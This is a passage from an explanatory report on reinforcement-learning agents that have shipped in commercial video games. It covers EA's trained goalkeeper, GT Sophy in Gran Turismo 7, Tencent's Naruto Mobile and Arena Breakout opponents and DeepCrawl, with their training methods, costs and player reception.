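The experienced player found the trained keeper "much more realistic" and more enjoyable to face. One-on-one attacks and passes across the box were no longer almost certain goals. A professional goalkeeper praised the trained keeper for moving forward to close down a striker entering the box, whereas the built-in keeper tended to wait on its line.

These comments are specific and believable, but they come from very few people. Professional advice had shaped the rewards, so a goalkeeper's approval partly confirms that the agent learned what EA trained it to do. Nobody asked a group of judges to distinguish the trained keeper from one controlled by a person, as researchers did in the navigation tests, and EA did not compare the trained keeper's movements with recordings of people playing in goal. The player may also have preferred the trained keeper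 because it was harder to beat.

The trained keeper moved less convincingly than the old one, with noisier movement despite the penalty for jerkiness. Sestini and colleagues say this did not affect its final performance, but a keeper that performs well can still look wrong if it moves restlessly.

Sestini and colleagues believe that training with data from human players would help the goalkeeper cope with the attacks people invent, but they do not yet know how to separate and use data from different kinds of players.

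### What a smaller studio would be missing

Sestini and colleagues write that their results make the approach possible for other studios "even with limited compute resources". That is fair for the computing alone, since many small studios own a comparable machine. But the method started from a finished football game with computer strikers to train against, a working goalkeeper to record and a test suite built by experts. EA also had a research division, professional goalkeepers and a team of testers.

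The task was also much smaller than controlling a whole opponent. The network chose three numbers, and other code handled tactics, passing and ball control. Its low cost shows that a studio can improve one weak part of an existing AI with far less hardware than OpenAI Five used. It is not evidence of what a full team of convincing footballers would cost, because EA did not try to train one.

### The goalkeeper in EA Sports FC 26

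The revised paper reports that EA adopted the method for the latest game in the series, and the company's public statements support this. In *Pitch Notes*, Sabatino, Navarro and Caleffi (2025) announced goalkeeper positioning based on reinforcement learning as one of the biggest updates in EA Sports FC 26. The system runs only on PCs and the newer consoles. It positions the keeper only in certain situations and switches off when he makes a save or a catch. The announcement doesn't list those situations, so players cannot tell how much of a match the network controls.

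EA (2026) later credited the system to its football team, its research division SEED and the group behind Frostbite, its game engine, which runs the network during play. The article repeats the research paper's 10% and 50% figures but adds no measurements from FC 26. That game also changed how goalkeepers read shots and where they deflect the ball, so even a clear improvement would not show how much the trained positioning contributed.

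It is less certain whether EA still uses the network. *Gameplay Deep Dive* (Lopes, 2026) describes the main changes to play in EA Sports FC 27 and does not mention goalkeeper positioning, though EA may have had nothing new to announce about it.

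## Which trained agents have shipped in commercial games?

The best-documented example is GT Sophy, which has been a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7 since November 2023. To ship it, Sony AI had to make the agent more versatile and easier to beat. Patrick MacAlpine, a Sony AI researcher, considers this in many ways harder than beating the champions in 2021. Tencent has also developed trained opponents for two of its games, the fighting game Naruto Mobile and the shooter Arena Breakout, and EA adopted its trained goalkeeper for EA Sports FC 26.

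### GT Sophy's four releases

GT Sophy first became available to players in February 2023, in a special mode that lasted until the end of March. Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* (2023) explains that the release was meant to show the developers how people reacted. The release also tested whether the network could run in real time on a PlayStation 5, the only console that supports GT Sophy.

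| Version | Released | Where players race it | Cars and tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race Together | February 2023 | Temporary mode | Four fixed pairings of car and track |
| 2.0 | November 2023 | Quick Race | More than 340 cars, nine tracks |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Custom Race | More than 500 cars, 19 tracks |
| 3.0 | December 2025 | Power Pack, sold for $29.99 | 50 new races, with dirt and snow for the first time |

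GT Sophy 2.0 could race against 95% of the car models that players could own, according to Sony AI (2023). The game kept its built-in AI alongside GT Sophy. Players chose between the two before a Quick Race, according to Gran Turismo's official guide, and GT Sophy was not available in other events on the same tracks.

Version 2.1 let players pick and tune GT Sophy's cars and set the rates of tyre wear and fuel consumption (Sony AI, 2025). Version 3.0 is available only in the Power Pack, which GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo 7 Power Pack DLC* (2025) describes as the game's first paid expansion. Sony AI's history of the project, published in July 2026, lists no newer version.

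### One network for hundreds of cars

Each of the 2021 GT Sophy agents drove one car on one track. Version 2.0 covered at least 340 cars on nine tracks, or 3,060 pairings, which is far too many to train a separate agent for each. Players could also choose from nine kinds of dry tyre, each with a different grip, making at least 27,540 combinations.

Sony AI instead trained a network to drive many cars and gave it a description of the car it was driving. Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality* (2024) reports that the first versions drove much worse than agents trained on a single car. The developers had about 50 measurements of each car, but only some helped.

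To find the useful ones, the team used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output. It compares the output with and without an input, averaged over the possible combinations of the other inputs. With only two inputs, drivetrain (which wheels the engine turns) and weight, the calculation is

influence of drivetrain = ½ [ f(drivetrain) − f(neither) ] + ½ [ f(both) − f(weight) ]

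Suppose the network sets the throttle to 0.40 when given neither the car's drivetrain nor its weight, 0.60 when given only the drivetrain, 0.45 when given only the weight, and 0.67 when given both. The drivetrain's influence is the average of its effect without and with the weight, ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.22 = 0.21. The weight's influence, calculated the same way, is 0.06. In the real analysis, the drivetrain was among the most important inputs, while a car's weight without fuel was a poor indicator of how it behaved in a race.

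A car's description stays the same throughout a race, while its position and its rivals' positions change constantly. GT Sophy also drove better, and came much closer to the single-car agents, when one part of its network processed the changing information in the same way for every car before combining it with the description.

### Testing on a thousand consoles

An agent in a game that millions of people play will meet almost every situation the game allows, while a research agent only has to win a few races. People often did things that GT Sophy had never encountered in training, and it sometimes responded by veering off the road. The team saved those moments and turned them into training exercises, as it had done for the 2021 races. GT Sophy also sometimes spun out when four or more cars were directly ahead. A deadline was too close for the developers to create exercises for this problem,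 so they limited the number of cars it took into account.

Testing every car on every track by hand could have taken Polyphony Digital hundreds of hours. Sony AI automated the tests and ran them on more than 1,000 PlayStations at once. In some tests, GT Sophy started last and had to pass as many cars driven by the game's built-in AI as possible. In others, it drove all 20 cars in a race where every car was the same model.

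The team first rejected any version that was too slow or had too many collisions. From the rest, it kept the versions that no other version beat on every measure, which form the Pareto border. Suppose version A laps in 100 seconds with two collisions per race, B in 101 seconds with one, and C in 102 seconds with three. A and B stay because A is faster and B has fewer collisions, but C is dropped because A is faster and has fewer collisions. The remaining versions raced with every car, and Polyphony's experts drove against them.

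Even the best version of GT Sophy could not drive some cars reliably, so Sony AI left them out. A studio could also ship a trained opponent that handles most but not all of its game, if the old built-in AI is still there for the rest.

### Making a champion beatable

In the first release, the designers made GT Sophy easier to beat mainly by giving it slower cars. Players chose beginner, intermediate or expert and raced against four GT Sophy cars, and the player's car was faster at every level. Only a separate one-on-one mode gave both sides equal cars. Using slower cars requires no new training, but a slow car driven almost perfectly does not behave like a car driven by a beginner.

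For version 2.0, Sony AI also changed the training, including the number of opponents, their starting positions and the rewards for sportsmanship. The team again had trouble assigning blame for collisions, and the more precisely it tried to define a collision, the more aggressive the agent became.

In one experiment on making the agent slower, the researchers encouraged it to explore different ways of controlling how much its tyres slipped. At an extreme setting it did drive more slowly, but by drifting and spinning in full circles along the track, so a beginner would have learned little from racing against it. Sony AI later trained this behaviour on purpose and showed it at an exhibition.

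### What players and reviewers thought

GTPlanet's *Hands On With Gran Turismo Sophy* describes the agent as faster than the writer but enjoyable to defend against for a lap, because it waited for a safe chance to pass. A player in the forum thread *Your Experiences With GT Sophy* was impressed by the agent's clean driving but wanted it to race more like a human, occasionally braking at the wrong point, reacting no faster than a person and dropping back to regroup after a failed pass.

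Reviews of version 3.0 were mixed. O'Carroll's *Game review* praised it as "challenging, aggressive and vindictive". DG-Edge's *Gran Turismo 7* praised its defending and occasional clever moves but complained that it braked too early and kept to narrow lines. In one race, the AI cars pitted unnecessarily when the weather changed, and the reviewer won easily. The 2021 agent was already weak at planning beyond the next few corners, and such planning matters much more in races of up to 24 hours.

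These are the opinions of a few enthusiasts. Sony AI reports strong support from players, but its announcements include no figures on how many choose GT Sophy over the built-in AI or whether it makes them play longer.

### Naruto Mobile and its 400 characters

Tencent has published figures for Shūkai, the trained opponent in Naruto Mobile. The game has more than 100 million registered users. It also has more than 400 characters, who fight one-on-one, so there are over 160,000 possible match-ups (400 × 400), too many to practise individually.

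*Advancing DRL Agents in Commercial Fighting Games* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes training one network on only 13% of the characters. For 400 characters, that is 52, or about 2,700 match-ups, less than 2% of the total. An agent trained this way could easily memorise what those 52 do and fail against the rest. To prevent this, the researchers withheld the names of characters and moves from some of their networks. A network given an opponent's name can learn that this character usually follows a kick with a throw. Without the name, it has to rely on numbers that mean the same for every character, such as the opponent's health, the area an attack will hit and the time until a skill is ready again.

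The training league follows AlphaStar's, except that the main agent never gets its opponent's name, and in one version it doesn't get its own character's name either. The league exploiters get both names, so they quickly become strong with the 52 training characters and give the main agent better practice. Zhang and colleagues report that mixing the networks improved sample efficiency by 22%, and that Shūkai played consistently well with all the game's characters.

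This result is useful for any game that keeps adding characters. If a new fighter uses the same kinds of attacks as the old ones, the agent may be able to play it without retraining. A character with an entirely new kind of move would be a harder test.

Tencent wanted a training partner that players could beat. The agent makes decisions less often than it could, to match human reaction speed, and each difficulty level has its own probability that a chosen action is carried out. A small change in that probability has a large effect on combinations of moves. If three moves must all succeed, then

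at 90% per move: 0.9³ = 73%

at 60% per move: 0.6³ = 22%

The weaker opponent still picks the right action but often fails to carry it out, which is closer to how a novice plays than simply giving the fighter less health. The researchers also found three common styles in recordings of players (balanced, cautious and aggressive) and wrote a reward function for each. The cautious agent is rewarded for winning while losing as little health as possible.

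After release, Tencent ran an A/B test, giving different groups of players different versions of the game. Zhang and colleagues report that over 50% of players returned the next day, over 20% after a week and over 10% after 30 days. Those rates reflect the appeal of the whole game, so the growth in retention, which averaged 4% and reached 5% at most, is a better measure of Shūkai's effect. If that growth is relative, the average gain would raise a next-day rate of 50% to 52%. This is a small change for an individual player but valuable in a game with millions of players. The test is stronger evidence than any of the reviews of GT Sophy, but it does not show which part of the system players liked, since they encountered the agent's strength, styles and mistakes together.

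### Arena Breakout's mixture of rules and training

*Training Interactive Agent in Large FPS Game Map with Rule-enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the Private Military Company Agent, which Tencent built for Arena Breakout. The game's maps are so large that an agent that learned only by trial and error would spend much of its training getting lost. Tencent's agent therefore combines reinforcement learning with hand-written shooting rules and a navigation mesh, a simplified map of the surfaces a character can walk on. Games have long used such meshes to find routes.

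The trained network decides when to switch the mesh on, according to a talk at CEDEC, a Japanese conference for game developers. The agent can follow a computed route to cross the map, and can leave that route in a fight to use a wall or a slope for cover. Tencent used rules to control shooting, as EA did in Battlefield 6. This also makes difficulty easier to control, because a designer can make a soldier's aim worse without retraining its movement.

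### DeepCrawl on one cheap graphics card

DeepCrawl is a much smaller game, made at the universities of Florence and Cambridge, which Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2019) present as a playable prototype for phones. It was available in the app stores, but as a research project it had no sales target. Sestini later worked on EA's goalkeeper.

The player explores a dungeon and fights archers, warriors and rangers in rooms of at most ten by ten squares. The game is turn-based, and each character has 17 possible actions. Training used PPO on a GTX 1050 Ti, an inexpensive consumer graphics card, and took about two days for each type of enemy. The finished system needs about 12 megabytes of storage, and any number of archers can share one network.

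The reward function fits on one line:

reward = −0.01 per turn − 0.1 for an impossible move + 10 × share of health left after a win

An enemy that wins in 30 turns with half its health gets 5 − 0.3 = 4.7 points. Training starts against an opponent that dies from a single hit, and the fights get harder as the enemy improves. The three types of enemy have the same reward but different strengths, so the archer learns to keep its distance without a specific reward for doing so.

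In early experiments, the researchers easily trained enemies that nobody could beat, but they were no fun to play against. The researchers weakened the final enemies in two ways. During training, the enemies fought an opponent that moved at random, so they never learned to counter a clever player. In the finished game, they choose among their actions according to the network's probabilities instead of always taking the best one. If the network assigns a 70% probability to attacking and 20% to retreating, the enemy will retreat about one time in five. This randomness also keeps the enemy from repeating the same moves forever.

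Ten experienced players each tried the game for about an hour and answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they gave it 5.8 for fun and 5.7 for enemy intelligence, and they mostly disagreed that the enemies made counterintuitive moves. (Averages such as 6.18 are impossible with ten whole-number answers but possible with eleven, so the reported number of testers is probably wrong.) Nobody played a version with hand-scripted enemies, so the ratings may reflect the game as much as its AI.

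### Changing an agent's style while it plays

GT Sophy, Shūkai and DeepCrawl all needed new training for each new style of play. Capobianco and colleagues avoided this with the method behind the adjustable Gran Turismo agent described earlier. The reward has a fixed part for the task and an adjustable part for each style:

r = r_task + θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂ + … + θₙrₙ

The agent receives the reward weights θ as input, and they change between training episodes. Suppose a spear blow earns 3 points for damage plus the melee weight, while an explosive earns 10 points. When the melee weight is 0, the explosive earns more, so the agent learns to use explosives. When the weight is 9, the spear blow earns 12, so the agent learns to use the spear when the melee weight is high.

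The main test used Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game in which the heroine, Aloy, fights animal-like machines. The agent controlled her through a virtual gamepad, with limits on which buttons it could press together. It learned 18 adjustable styles. To reduce the practice needed, training used each stored step five times, once with its original reward weights and four times with random ones, and calculated the step's reward under each. The machines react the same way whatever the agent's reward is, so the stored steps remain valid under the new weights. Without this reuse, both the win rate and the match with the requested style dropped sharply.

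The researchers trained five agents and ran 57,000 battles against 19 kinds of machine. They measured how closely an agent followed most requested styles by the share of damage it dealt in that way, and for removing canisters, by the share of canisters removed.

| Requested style | Match with the request | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Almost 100% |
| Traps | 98% | 92% |
| Spear and other melee attacks | 90% | 83% |
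| Fire | 84% | 98% |
| Electric shock | 41% | 99% |
| Removing canisters | 37% | 96% |

When the researchers changed the requested weapon mid-fight, the agent took an average of 3.5 decisions, or 0.7 seconds, to switch. It also won 95% of its battles against a flying machine, although none of its training opponents could fly. It beat a single Thunderjaw, a large machine, 75% of the time, but two at once only 23% of the time.

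The agent sometimes followed a request in ways a designer might not want. When asked to remove parts from a machine, it used explosives that blew off several at once, because the reward was the same for detaching a part and destroying it. The five agents favoured different weapons for the same elemental style, so a designer who retrains after changing the game could get an opponent that behaves differently.

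In Gran Turismo, setting the agent to save tyres or fuel let it drive up to 60% farther before a pit stop but slowed each lap by two to three seconds. An agent that normally stops after ten laps could last 16, losing 32 to 48 seconds over that distance, so saving is worthwhile only if a pit stop would take longer than that. Another setting controls how much sideways space the agent leaves its rivals. With a smaller gap, it won more often, both when chasing and when defending a lead, but it also hit other cars more often.

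Training the Horizon agent took about three days with one Nvidia H100 GPU and 100 copies of the game running without graphics. Using 50 copies worked almost as well. Many companies could afford this setup, but Sony's Guerrilla studio had to provide access to the game. The experiments were research, and the agent played the hero, so the results don't show how players would like an enemy trained this way. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that the agent could take over for people who find a fight too difficult.

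### Adding a new wish to a finished agent

A style weight helps only if somebody thought of the style before training. Residual-MPPI, a method from a team led by researchers at Berkeley, adds a new preference to a finished agent by planning a short distance ahead. At each moment, the computer generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and scores it:

S = Σ γᵗ [ r_new + ω log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

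Here r_new is the reward for the new goal, such as staying farther from the edge of the track. The second term, weighted by ω, lowers the score of actions that the original policy π would rarely choose. This keeps the car driving like GT Sophy where the new goal is irrelevant. The computer then averages the sequences with weights proportional to e^(S/λ), where a smaller λ gives the highest-scoring sequences more weight. For example, if three sequences start with steering of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 and score 1, 2 and 3, then with λ = 1 their weights are 9%, 24% and 67%, and the car steers at about 0.06. The car carries out that first action, and the computer plans again.

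Sony AI reports that this method could customise GT Sophy with as few as 100 laps of data, while Residual-SAC, which learns the change through more reinforcement learning, needed 80,000. At two minutes a lap, that is 3.3 hours of driving compared with 2,667. Sony's own setup of ten consoles, each running 20 cars, could drive 80,000 laps in about 13 hours, so the saving matters most to someone with a single console.

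The drawback is that the method needs a lot of computation during play. If the computer tried 500 sequences of 15 steps, it would have to make 7,500 predictions for every decision, or 75,000 a second for one car. A console that is also drawing the race may not have time to make them. A studio could still use the method during development to try out a change before paying to train a small network that includes it.

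Language models can help at an earlier stage by writing the reward function, as in the system by Ma, Subramanian and colleagues described earlier. A designer can ask for an agent that will "drive fast while staying on the track and avoiding collisions". This saves design work but requires more training, because the system trains a new agent for every reward it compares. If it tried ten rewards in each of five rounds, and each training run cost as much as one of GT Sophy's, the GPU time alone would cost $6,200 to $35,600. That is cheap compared with a specialist's salary. However, the system is of little use to a designer who cannot describe the desired behaviour in words.

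### Who could ship them

Few other companies could have assembled the resources Sony had for GT Sophy, one feature of one game. Sony made the PlayStation, owned the studio behind Gran Turismo and ran a cloud service with many consoles. Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Gran Turismo Sophy* says this service ran tens of thousands of simulations at once, which is plausible if it counts each car as a simulation, since 1,000 consoles with 20 cars each make 20,000. Sony also wrote the software that runs the agent's neural network on the PlayStation 5.

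Tencent's advantage was partly the size of its audience. Detecting a rise in next-day retention from 50% to 52% takes roughly 10,000 players in each group, by a common rule of thumb. Tencent could easily find that many among Naruto Mobile's players. A small studio might sell fewer copies than that in total, so it would have to rely on playtests like DeepCrawl's and could miss an effect of this size.

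DeepCrawl is the only one of these games that didn't come from a platform owner or a large publisher, and a single prototype can't establish a pattern. But its low cost has clear causes. Fights lasted at most 100 turns, the network received the game's state directly, and the enemies didn't need to beat experts. Because the game was turn-based, the network also didn't have to respond within a few milliseconds. The developers built the game in Unity with a free toolkit that connects games to learning software, so they avoided the work that occupied Sony's researchers for years.

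They were also machine-learning researchers, and most small studios have none on staff. They could choose a game to suit their method, and they picked a dungeon crawler partly because the genre has few rules. A studio usually has a game first and then looks for an opponent for it.
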